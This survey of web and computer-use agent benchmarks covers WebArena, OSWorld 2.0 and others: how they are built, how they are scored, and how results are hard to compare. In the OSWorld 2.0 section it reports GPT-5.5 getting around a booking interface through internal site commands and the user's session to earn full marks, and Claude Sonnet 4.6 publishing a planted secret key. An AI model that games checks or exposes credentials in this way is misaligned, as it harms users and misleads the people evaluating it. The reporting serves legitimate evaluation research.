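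Step scores have become a poor guide to how capable the strongest models are. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5, paired with a separate model for locating controls, on a corrected version of Multimodal-Mind2Web. It scored 47.7% on new tasks, 45.0% on new websites and 48.2% on new domains. Its score on new tasks is lower than the 52.0% that the much weaker Flan-T5-XL achieved in 2023. The comparison is rough because Flan-T5-XL had trained on the dataset and could choose from a shortlist. Still, many of GPT-5's errors are probably reasonable actions that were marked wrong because they differ from the recording.

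Yang and colleagues' own eight-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5% on the same test, ahead of GPT-5's 47.0%. On Online-Mind2Web, a successor that uses live websites, GPT-5 was slightly ahead, at 29.7% to 28.0%. SeeAct is still used as a baseline harness for Online-Mind2Web. The *SeeAct* page of Princeton University's HAL leaderboard lists ten models released in 2025, with success rates from 26.67% to 42.33%.

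The similar names make some recent claims ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch post from September 2026, reports a 1.9-fold increase in task speed over GPT-5.6 Sol on "the Mind2Web benchmark", without specifying the version or giving a success rate. It probably means Online-Mind2Web, because an agent working from recordings only predicts the next action and never completes a task. The figure also combines the new model with an updated harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it doesn't show how much faster the model itself is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, does name Online-Mind2Web, and reports a success rate of 92.8% from screenshots alone.

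## WebArena and VisualWebArena, working copies of websites checked by final state

WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, gives agents working copies of several kinds of website that run on the researcher's own computers. Unlike recorded pages, these copies respond to an agent's mistakes, so it can go back after a wrong click, and a final-state check can show what the agent changed.

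### Websites with a history

Zhou and colleagues chose the sites after going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They settled on an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for hosting code, and the administration pages where a shop's owner manages products and reviews. They added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad for notes, an offline copy of the English Wikipedia and user manuals. The sites run on the kind of open-source software real businesses use, and most of their content comes from real websites. The shop has about 90,000 products, the forum has 127,390 posts and the code site has 300 projects.

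In WebArena, unlike in WebShop, the agent acts for a user with an existing account and history. In the shop, the user is a customer who has placed more than 35 orders over two years. On the administration pages, the user is an owner with permission to change everything. Tasks can therefore involve old orders, existing reviews or the user's own projects. A stored cookie signs the agent in at the start.

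The agent can also keep several browser tabs open and carry information between sites. In one task, it has to plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums by finding them on Wikipedia, working out a good order on the map and writing the route into a file on the code site.

### Tasks from templates

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks as templates with blanks. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and filling in different pairs of sites gives different tasks. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, an average of about 3.3 each.

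The benchmark is therefore less varied than one might expect from 812 tasks, and an agent can benefit from knowing the templates. *ActionEngine* (2026), for example, describes an agent that maps each website in advance and corrects the map by practising on one task per template. The practice tasks are not the test tasks, but the agent is still tested on websites and templates it already knows.

Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. Copying one code project to the user's account takes a few clicks, while copying every project that belongs to Facebook requires repeating those clicks and keeping track of which projects are done. GPT-4 completed every version of only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined.

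Some tasks are deliberately impossible, to test whether an agent will say that it can't do something instead of making up an answer. For example, the shop doesn't publish a phone number, so an agent asked for one should answer "N/A".

### How a program checks the result

For lookups, the scoring program requires an exact match when the answer is a single name, such as the customer with the most cancelled orders. If the task is to find a customer's name and email address, the answer only has to contain both. When an answer can be written in many ways, GPT-4 judges whether the meaning is the same, for instance whether "2:58" is the same walking time as "2h58min".

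A language model marks 82 tasks, and in 49 of them it only has to recognise a date or a length of time written in a different format. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 39.

For tasks that change a website, a program inspects the site after the attempt. One task is to post a question on the forum asking whether a person needs a car in New York City. The program finds the address of the latest post, opens it and reads the text. The agent passes only if the address contains "/f/nyc", which shows that the post is in the New York forum, and the text contains "a car in NYC".

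The agent can word the rest of the post as it likes, but the phrase test is crude. It would pass a post that says "I just bought a car in NYC" and fail one that asks "Do I need a car in New York City?" The program also checks only the latest post, so it would miss an earlier copy that the agent had put in the wrong forum. ServiceNow's corrected release replaces this kind of phrase matching with comparisons that allow for differences in format.

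### Resetting the sites

Each website comes as a Docker image, a package containing the site's software and data. A researcher can delete the running site and start a new one from the image, which restores the original data in a few seconds to a minute. The project's instructions, in a copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, tell users to do this after running all 812 tasks.

Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that changes from one task can therefore affect later ones. Suppose an agent buys shampoo by mistake, and a later task asks when the customer last bought shampoo. The reference answer would then be out of date, so the program would mark a correct answer as wrong. The size of this effect presumably depends on the order of the tasks and on how many stray changes the agent makes.

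### The first results

The best agent in 2023 was GPT-4, which read each page as an accessibility tree and reasoned in writing before each action. It completed 14.41% of the tasks with a limit of 30 steps. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version with a sentence in its instructions telling it to stop if it believed a task was impossible, which lowered the score to 11.70%.

| GPT-4's instructions | Possible tasks completed | Impossible tasks recognised | Overall |
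|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence about impossible tasks | 67 of 776 (8.6%) | 28 of 36 (77.8%) | 11.70% |
| Without it | 101 of 776 (13.0%) | 16 of 36 (44.4%) | 14.41% |

The counts follow from the published percentages. With the extra sentence, GPT-4 recognised more of the impossible tasks but also wrongly declared 54.9% of the possible ones impossible.

A very low score on WebArena is weak evidence of ability, because an agent that answered "N/A" to every task without opening a page would get 36 of 812 right, or 4.4%. Google's text-bison-001 scored 5.05% in the original tests.

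Five computer science students attempted 170 of the tasks, each from a different template, and completed 78.24%, averaging 110 seconds per task. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving only part of the answer, or filling in only part of a form. They did better on tasks that involve navigating or changing a site (81.32%) than on lookups (74.68%). With a sample of 170, the true human rate could easily be six percentage points higher or lower. An agent could also exceed the human rate, since it could avoid many of these mistakes by reading the request carefully.

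### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Scores have since risen about fivefold, to 74.3% for WebTactix, an agent that explores several routes through a website in parallel and pools what it finds. Most of the high scores come from a general-purpose model in a custom harness, as with *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), which uses GPT-5. The dates and scores after 2023 in this table come from a tracker run by Steel.dev, which provides browsers for AI agents, and most are the developers' own figures.

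| Date | Agent | Main model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Original agent | GPT-4 | 14.4% |
| April 2024 | SteP | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.5% |
| October 2024 | AgentOccam-Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | 45.7% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | A model built on GPT-4o | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | IBM's CUGA | Undisclosed | 61.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
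| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.3% |

These scores measure a model and its harness together. SteP and AgentOccam-Judge both ran on GPT-4 Turbo, but AgentOccam-Judge made an extra call to the model to choose between possible actions. OpAgent uses Gemini 3 Pro to plan the task, review progress and summarise it, and a separate 72-billion-parameter model for grounding.

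The test conditions also differ. The agent in *Surfer 2* (2025) received extra instructions for each category of task, an approach loosely based on OpenAI's use of separate prompts for each site. Five copies of GPT-4.1 then voted on whether its answers were right. NVIDIA gave its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model 100 steps per task, while the agent in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) had 30. Chance can also produce a gap of two or three points on 812 tasks. The rise from 14% to over 70% is far too large to explain this way, but the order of the top three agents means very little.

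WebTactix was still first on the tracker in late November 2026, nine months after its result. Agents have probably not reached their limit, because the main models in the top four entries all date from 2025, and the tracker can't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Several newer entries are about getting good results from smaller models. WebChallenger, from June 2026, scored 56.3% with a main model of 32 billion parameters. In October, NVIDIA reported 50.9% for a version of Nemotron compressed to 24 gigabytes.

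### Scores by site

WebTactix also reports results for each site. Its overall figure of 74.34% leaves out 13 runs that ended without a valid verdict. The table below counts those runs as failures, which lowers the figure to 73.2%.

| Site | Tasks | Completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 106 | 89 | 84.0% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 143 | 78.6% |
| Shop | 187 | 139 | 74.3% |
| Map | 109 | 79 | 72.5% |
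| Code hosting | 180 | 118 | 65.6% |
| More than one site | 48 | 26 | 54.2% |
| All | 812 | 594 | 73.2% |

The agent completed 74.3% of tasks on a single site but only 54.2% of the 48 tasks that involved more than one. With so few multi-site tasks, its true rate on them could be anywhere from about 40% to 68%, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. Multi-site tasks require the agent to carry a name, an address or a list from one site to another and use it correctly on pages with a different layout.

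As scores rose, researchers wrote harder tasks for the same websites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) adds 532 tedious tasks, designed so that a failure points to a particular weakness such as poor memory. Like WebArena, it scores agents mainly on the final outcome.

### VisualWebArena and tasks that need pictures

An agent can do WebArena's tasks from text alone. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) has 910 tasks that also require it to understand images. Many shopping requests require this, since the listing for a green polo shirt may not mention the colour. The benchmark keeps WebArena's shop and forum and adds a classified-advertisements site with 65,955 listings. A quarter of the requests include an image. In one, the user asks the agent to find something like what the man in a photo is wearing and add it to their wish list. Forty-six of the tasks are impossible, and the agent has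 to give the reason.

The checks start with WebArena's methods. For a request to buy the cheapest red blanket in a certain category, the checking program opens the customer's latest order and looks for the right product code and the word "Red". This is good evidence that the agent ordered the blanket, because it comes from the shop's record and not from the agent's account. But the check doesn't test the quantity, so an order for three blankets would pass.

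When many products would satisfy a request, the program can't check the purchase against a single product code. Koh and colleagues therefore used a small vision model, BLIP-2, to answer questions about the product's picture. In the wish-list task, BLIP-2 must answer "yes" when asked whether the item is a polo shirt and whether it is green. When the task is to post a particular image, the program requires the posted image's similarity to the original to be above a threshold. Another check fails an answer that contains forbidden text, which stops an agent from passing by listing everything it can see.

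Koh and colleagues also tested a method, based on Set-of-Marks, for making screenshots easier to use. A script draws a numbered box around every button, link and field on the page. The agent can then refer to a control by its number, though it still has to match the number to the right picture.

| Agent | Observation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Accessibility tree | 7.25% |
| GPT-4 | Accessibility tree and image captions | 12.75% |
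| GPT-4V | Accessibility tree, captions and screenshot | 15.05% |
| GPT-4V | Numbered screenshot and captions | 16.37% |
| People | Ordinary web page | 88.70% |

Written captions for the images helped GPT-4 more than numbered boxes helped GPT-4V. The boxes gave GPT-4V only 12 more successes across the 910 tasks. It had ten more on the forum and four more on the classified site, where small pictures often sit close together, but two fewer on the shopping site. Gemini Pro did slightly worse with the boxes. These results are weak evidence that numbered boxes help in general, though they may well help a strong model on a crowded page.

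The human result comes from seven college students who attempted 230 tasks. One put an item in the shopping cart when asked to add it to the wish list. Others searched for a forum post for five or ten minutes, then gave up and assumed the task was impossible. They often didn't look at every product before deciding which was cheapest. Koh and colleagues expected that strong agents could do better than people at this kind of patient search.

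Scores on VisualWebArena have also risen, though it remains the harder of the two benchmarks. In 2024, an agent built on GPT-4o reached 26.4% by trying different sequences of actions and returning to the most promising page. WebChallenger reached 48.7% in 2026 using small open models. That is three times the first GPT-4V result but 40 points below the students' score.

State also carries over in VisualWebArena, and some of its tasks are more sensitive to it. According to Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, researchers must reset all its sites before testing a new agent, and must reset one site again for certain tasks.

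### WorkArena and business software

Many transactions at work happen in company software rather than on familiar sites like WebArena's shop and forum. WorkArena tests agents on one such platform, made by ServiceNow. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* lists its basic tasks as creating records, filtering and sorting lists, ordering items from a catalogue, reading charts and finding the right part of the platform. To create a record, the agent has to put each value in the right field and submit the form, much as it would to return a purchase to an online shop.

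Kerboua and colleagues count 33 templates in WorkArena, which generate 19,912 versions of its tasks. So many versions make it hard for an agent to succeed by memorising particular values, but they don't make the work much more varied, since an agent that can create one kind of record with one set of values can probably do it with another. A sequel, WorkArena++, has 682 longer tasks that require the agent to plan and combine these basic operations. Both benchmarks use only ServiceNow, so a high score could come from knowing its menus well.

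### WebArena-Pro

WebArena-Pro, which Kerboua and colleagues published in 2026, covers many more kinds of software. It has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, including email, team chat, personal finance, customer support, travel booking and design tools. Each application imitates how people use a well-known service, such as Slack or Airbnb, without copying all of its features. Two of the applications store files but have different layouts and permission systems, so an agent can't rely on having learned just one.

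The benchmark restores the original data before each task, so an accidental purchase can't affect the next result. Each of the 300 tasks has its own template. 96 of them involve at least two applications, and 79 require information from audio or video.

Kerboua and colleagues score each task against a set of written criteria. In one task, the agent has to read a team's chat and record in a new file that a client meeting has moved to next Thursday. The criteria cover both the agent's actions (it opened the chat history and entered the right file name) and the outcome (the file exists and gives the new date). A criterion also fails if it depends on an earlier one that the agent failed. The agent gets credit for the task only if it meets every criterion.

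A program first checks the application's data or looks for required words in the answer. When a criterion has one unambiguous result, such as an exact name, this check is final. Otherwise, a failed check goes to a program that looks for patterns in the agent's actions and, if that fails too, to a language model that reads the trajectory. An agent that reached the right result in an unexpected way can therefore still pass. Because a pass at any stage is final but a later stage can reverse a fail, errors are more likely to raise scores than lower them.

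An earlier abstract of *WebArena-Pro* gave the best score as 37.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the November 2026 version, two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, share the best score of 62.3%. The table also includes OpenCode, another coding agent, and GenericAgent, a basic BrowserGym harness.

| Harness and model | One application | Several applications | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
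| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 67.2% | 52.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.7% | 55.2% | 62.3% |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 66.2% | 49.0% | 60.7% |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9% | 37.5% | 48.0% |
| GenericAgent, Gemma 4 31B | 38.2% | 13.5% | 30.3% |

Every agent in the table scores lower on tasks that span several applications, as WebTactix did on WebArena. The drop is smaller for the strongest agents. Claude Code's score falls by about a sixth, and Gemma's by almost two-thirds.

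The jump from 37.0% to 62.3% reflects both newer models and different harnesses, and Kerboua and colleagues caution that their comparisons generally can't separate the two. Every agent was allowed up to 50 browser actions per task, but some used far more computing power than others. Running all 300 tasks cost $166 with Codex and $386 with Claude Code, or about 55 cents and $1.29 per task.

A score of 62.3% on WebArena-Pro isn't necessarily worse than 73% on WebArena. While building WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues had an agent try each proposed task and discarded those it solved at the first attempt, which removed easy tasks that real users might request often. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing strong agents than for estimating how often one would succeed on everyday requests.

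### What self-hosting makes possible and what it leaves out

A private copy lets researchers test different agents on the same shop, with the same stock and orders, months or years apart. They can also read the database directly and let an agent make mistakes that would be expensive on a real site. An agent that tries several routes in parallel does no harm in WebArena, but in a real shop it might place the same order once per route, so a high score from this kind of search is weaker evidence that the agent could safely handle a customer's money.

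Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites partly because CAPTCHAs and unexpected changes to pages would make comparisons unfair. Real users have to deal with both. WebArena also makes logging in much easier. The agent starts already logged in to its accounts, and the original instructions direct it to a page that lists every username and password. A real login might require a code sent to the customer's phone.

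WebArena has only one shop, so it can't test whether an agent that has learned to use its checkout could use another shop's. The 20 applications in WebArena-Pro are a better test of this, but they are still copies whose data and features the researchers chose.

Self-hosted sites also need maintenance. *Web$hell* (2026) used ServiceNow's release of WebArena but reports results for only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the Wikipedia data that the other 23 require could not be downloaded during setup.

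## OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, tests on a whole computer

Many web transactions depend on something outside the browser. A customer returning a cracked kettle might have to attach a photo saved on the desktop or find the receipt in an email program. WebArena can't test this because its agents work only on websites. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a whole computer, with a browser, an email program, office software, a media player and the user's files.

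OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder does no harm to a real machine. A researcher can then restore the virtual machine from a snapshot, a stored copy of its complete state.

### A prepared start and a check at the end

Many of the tasks start partway through the user's work, because that is often when people ask for help. For each task, a configuration file lists the snapshot to load, the files to download and the programs to open. The benchmark has 302 different starting states. In one task, the user is reading lecture notes while a music video plays, and wants to pause the video from the keyboard without leaving the notes. The agent has to find and change a setting in the media player.

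The agent observes the machine through a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. It acts by writing short lines of Python that control the mouse and keyboard, such as click(300, 540). It can also wait, declare the task done or declare it impossible, which is the right answer for 30 of the tasks. In the original experiments, an agent could take at most 15 steps.

OSWorld scores each attempt by checking the computer's final state, which may involve reading a saved spreadsheet or the browser's stored data. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions, because a function that checks a corrected spreadsheet can't check a rotated video. Writing and testing the check for each task took about two hours.

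In OSWorld, 46 of the tasks (12.5%) use only the Chrome browser, and 26 of those come from earlier datasets. Another 101 involve several programs, which can include the browser. An agent could fail every Chrome-only task and still score 87.5% by completing all the others, so a high overall score is weak evidence of skill at web transactions.

Some of the Chrome tasks involve changing only the browser itself. In one, quoted by Steel.dev, the agent has to turn on the "Do Not Track" setting. In another, the user wants to get rid of anything Amazon has saved to track them. The user never mentions cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, so the agent has to work out that it needs to delete them. It might open Chrome's privacy settings, search the list of stored site data for Amazon, delete the entries and declare the task done. The checking program then looks for any Amazon cookies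 left on the virtual machine.

A program that checked only whether Amazon's cookies were gone would also pass an agent that had deleted every cookie and signed the user out of every other site. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they had no efficient way to detect hidden side effects.

OSWorld also has less control over its websites than WebArena, because some tasks use live pages. In one task described in OSWorld's documentation, the agent saves a blog post as a PDF, and the scoring program compares the file with a PDF made from the same web address. The documentation warns that the blog's author could edit the page and the site might block the virtual machine. For tasks whose answers change over time, such as finding a researcher's citation count, the program looks up the current value when it scores the attempt.

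### From 12% to 90%

The best agent in the original experiments of April 2024, GPT-4 with an accessibility tree, completed 12.24% of the tasks. The best result from screenshots alone was 5.80%. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36%, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. Students also attempted 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions and completed 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds. The human success rate in WebArena's own study was 78%, so human baselines evidently depend a good deal on who takes the test and which tasks they get.

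GPT-4's results varied much more by type of task than the students' did. It completed 25.64% of tasks in the group that includes Chrome, the email program and the media player, but 2.97% of those involving several programs. The students completed 70.51% and 73.27%, respectively.

Scores rose quickly over the next two years:

| Date | Agent or model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% |
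| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from *OSWorld Extended*, a page on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results. The scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 come from the same site's pages on OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified. The two August results are from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official table. Fable 5 got its score in a single run of up to 100 steps, without using an accessibility tree or being able to act by writing code.

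The later scores are for a repaired version of the test, which XLANG Lab announced in July 2025 in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*. According to the official OSWorld site, researchers should compare new results only with other results on this version. The repairs are very unlikely to explain a rise from 12% to over 80%, but they make small differences between old and new scores meaningless.

By early 2026, the best models scored as well as the students, and they now score well above them. The comparison is a little unfair to people, since someone who used these programs every day would probably do better than a student seeing them for the first time. By mid-2026, the original tasks had become too easy to distinguish the best agents clearly. With 369 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 83.5% by nearly four points in either direction.

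### Longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a much harder successor. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original tasks were short and narrow, so high scores on them overstated how much real work agents could finish. The new benchmark has 108 workflows, each with a single goal and steps that depend on one another.

A skilled person would take a median of about 1.6 hours to complete an OSWorld 2.0 workflow, compared with roughly two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld. The 1.6 hours is an estimate, based on time ranges that two people gave for each workflow. A tool call is a single action, such as a click or a typed command. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, while agents needed about 30 steps for an original task.

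This version uses the browser far more, and 62 of its 108 workflows require it. Yuan and colleagues built 31 self-hosted websites, including imitations of Gmail, Booking.com, an online bank and several application portals. They renamed most of the sites, partly so that an agent that closed a tab wouldn't end up on the real Gmail by mistake. The sites start each workflow with matching data, so that a hotel charge at the bank agrees with the receipt in the inbox. The agent can also search the open web.

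Two features make the setting more like real work. In ten workflows, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and may change what it should do. Other workflows require the agent to ask the user a question. A language model plays the user and answers from a limited set of facts.

The scoring program checks the final state against an average of 27.25 weighted checkpoints, regardless of the order in which the agent met them. Programs determine most of the score, and a model judge determines the remaining 11.53%, on questions such as whether an email suits its context.

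### Three transactions

In one workflow, an academic wants to claim expenses for a conference and a talk at Stanford. The agent has to read the university's travel policy, find the receipts in an email inbox, compare them with bank charges and fill in a claim on an expenses site called ExpenseFlow. The employee number and cost centre appear only in an earlier claim, so the agent must open that as well.

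The receipts can be confusing, as real ones are. One, for a four-night stay, lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99. An agent that copies the room charge instead of the total will claim over $500 too little. The policy also gives a different account code for each type of expense, and the agent has to remember these until it reaches the form much later.

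Yuan and colleagues describe a 493-step run across five applications in which the agent filled in five expense lines, attached three documents it had assembled with a script, and submitted the claim. The run received a partial score of 0.76 because the agent entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Under binary completion the run scores zero, which seems fair, since a finance office might well send the claim back.

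Another workflow is an application for a DS-2019, a document that exchange students need for a US visa. The programme costs $18,000, but the student's bank certificate shows only $12,000, so the agent should stop and ask before submitting. Claude Opus 4.7 did this, checked the corrected certificate it received and submitted the application. It still lost marks, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a fault in how the scoring program standardised data. In a separate workflow, the agent fills in the DS-160, the visa application itself, while following a guide in another browser tab. The form includes a CAPTCHA and fields that appear only after certain answers.

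In the third example, the agent must select the Deluxe Suite at the hotel Le Meurice in Paris and stop at the checkout page, because the user will enter their personal details themselves. A promotional pop-up gets in the way and moves around the screen, so its close button has moved by the time the agent has studied a screenshot and clicked.

GPT-5.5 got full marks on this workflow without booking the way a customer would. After struggling with the pop-up and with buttons that didn't respond, it read the website's code, found the commands that the pages use internally and sent them itself, using the browser's login session. It then constructed the address of the checkout page itself. The test checks only the final state, not how the agent reached it, so the score is weaker evidence that the agent could book a room on a real site, which might block such commands or treat them as an attack.

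An agent can also earn a full score while doing damage elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues planted a fake secret access key in one of the files for a workflow that involved uploading a project to GitLab, a code-hosting site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the key and published it, but still scored 1.0 because such side effects are reported separately.

### Partial and binary scores

Small chances of error multiply over many checkpoints, as they do over the steps of a Mind2Web task. Suppose a workflow has 27 checkpoints of equal weight, and an agent passes each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. Its expected partial score is 95%, but its chance of completing the workflow is only

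0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25, or 25%.

In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of workflows. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed only about one workflow in eleven million. To complete 20.6% with independent checkpoints, it would have needed a 94.3% chance of passing each one.

Passes and failures must therefore cluster heavily. Workflows differ in difficulty, so an agent may meet every checkpoint in one and very few in another. Checkpoints within a workflow also depend on one another. For instance, an agent that never submits the expense claim will fail every check on the submitted claim, even if it read the receipts correctly.

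The two scores together show how far short the failed attempts fell. If *P* is the average partial score and *B* is the binary completion rate, the average partial score on failed workflows is

*F* = (*P* − *B*) / (1 − *B*).

Opus 4.8 finished about a fifth of the workflows, and its average score on the rest was (0.548 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206) ≈ 0.43. The typical failure was therefore much worse than one missed detail at the end, although near misses do happen, such as the 0.76 on the expense claim.

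The table applies this formula to some of the results that Yuan and colleagues published in June. Each agent could take up to 500 steps, and the first three could send several actions at once.

| Model | Partial score | Binary completion | Partial score on failed workflows | Cost per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% | $72.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% | $25.50 |
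| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% | $33.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% | 36% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% | 19% | $2.40 |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer workflows. It seems to have earned more of its score from workflows it didn't finish. However, the two models differ by only five or six finished workflows, which could be due to chance.

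Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed workflow, while GPT-5.5 cost about $196 per completed workflow. Claude Code's attempts on WebArena-Pro cost $1.29 each, probably mainly because the tasks are much shorter.

Agents completed shorter workflows more often. GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% of those that would take a person less than 45 minutes, and Opus 4.7 completed 20.0%. Neither completed any of the 17 that would take more than 163 minutes, but with so few workflows, an agent with a true success rate of up to about 16% could plausibly have failed them all.

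### Scores since June 2026

Both scores have risen considerably. Steel.dev lists results from the benchmark's authors and from AI companies, with notes on how each was obtained. A dash in the table means that Steel.dev gives no binary score.

| Agent or model | Partial score | Binary completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, with modified tasks and grading |
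| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's own run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | August release, offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | – | Anthropic's average over five runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | – | August release, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | August release, offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release, Meta's own harness |
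| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release, run by the benchmark's authors |

The rise from Opus 4.8 to Snorkel AI's run of Opus 5 is perhaps the best measure of progress, because both agents worked at maximum effort, with 500 steps and several actions at a time. The partial score rose by 13.5 points and binary completion by 10.8 points, or about 12 more finished workflows. Fable 5.1's 41.7% suggests further progress, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading. The list has no result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026.

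Newer models also come closer to succeeding on the workflows they fail. By the same formula as before, Opus 4.8 averaged 43% on its failed workflows, compared with 54% for Opus 5 in Snorkel AI's run and 62% for Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's modified run. When the newer models fail, they are still typically far from doing nearly everything right and missing one checkpoint.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Simular Sai has a higher partial score than Opus 5 in Snorkel AI's run, which has a higher one than Muse Spark 1.3, but the order is the opposite by binary completion. The gaps in binary completion are no more than about four workflows, so none of the three has a convincing lead in finished work. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts binary completion, so a reader could see a different leader on each.

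OpenAI also simulated response times on the offline subset and estimated that GPT-6 Astra would take about 40 minutes per workflow, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Yuan and colleagues say that researchers should compare scores only if they come from the same official release. Each release fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, scoring code and virtual machine, and any correction requires a new release. The first release is dated 24 June 2026. According to Steel.dev, a second release, dated 8 August, changed both the tasks and the grading. An agent could therefore score higher on the August release without being any better.

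Several companies also ran only part of the benchmark. OpenAI and Google reported scores on an offline subset, which presumably leaves out workflows that need the open internet. If those workflows are harder or less predictable than average, leaving them out raises the score.

Companies also summarise repeated runs differently. Anthropic averaged five runs of Opus 5, while Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon. The best of several runs by the same agent tends to be higher than their average. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's highest score at any level of reasoning effort.

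Results for the same model give a rough idea of how much the test conditions matter. GPT-5.6 Sol has partial scores of 62.6%, 62.7% and 65.7% in three reports, the highest being on the offline subset. Opus 5 has 68.3% in Snorkel AI's run, 70.2% on the offline subset in a table published by OpenAI, and 70.6% in Anthropic's own report. Conditions alone can therefore produce differences of two or three points. The gaps between GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon are mostly that small, so very little can be concluded from their order.

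The step budget can have a much larger effect. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page lists a partial score of 20.3% for Opus 4.7, compared with the 49.1% it earned with 500 steps. The lower-scoring run cost about a quarter as much, so the agent probably had far fewer steps.

The model judge is another source of difference. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with people on 98.5% of checkpoints in a test on 20 workflows. The other judges they tried agreed on 93.0% to 94.9%. Since a model decides only 11.53% of the total score, a judge that got 7% of its share wrong would change the average partial score by at most about 0.8 points. Binary completion is more sensitive to judging errors, because one wrong verdict can turn a perfect attempt into a failure.

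Some research teams change several test conditions at once. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the June release but let its agent type commands directly into the virtual machine, while most of the official baselines used only the mouse and keyboard. The agent's model, Qwen3.7-Plus, also served as the judge and the simulated user. It was not among the four judges that Yuan and colleagues had tested, and a model that grades its own work may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. If this agent scores higher than Qwen3.7-Plus did in the original tests, the harness may well be the reason, but part of the gain could come from the typed commands or a more lenient judge.

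## Trials on live websites and with real users

WebArena's shop and OSWorld 2.0's imitation bank change only when researchers change them. A shop on the open web can redesign its checkout at any time, block an agent as a suspected bot, or charge a real card for a mistaken order. Researchers still test agents on live websites because they can't learn from a copied website how an agent handles these problems.

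Live tasks go out of date quickly. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, which was then about two years old. They found that 47% either no longer worked or had outdated demonstrations.

Many sites try to block automated visitors with logins, CAPTCHAs and software that detects unnatural mouse movements or typing. Benchmark designers usually leave out the strictest sites, so scores are probably higher than they would be across the whole web.

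Purchases are especially hard to test on live websites because researchers can't reset a real shop after an agent places an order. Most live benchmarks therefore consist mainly of tasks that look up information, or stop the agent before it pays or submits anything.

### WebVoyager

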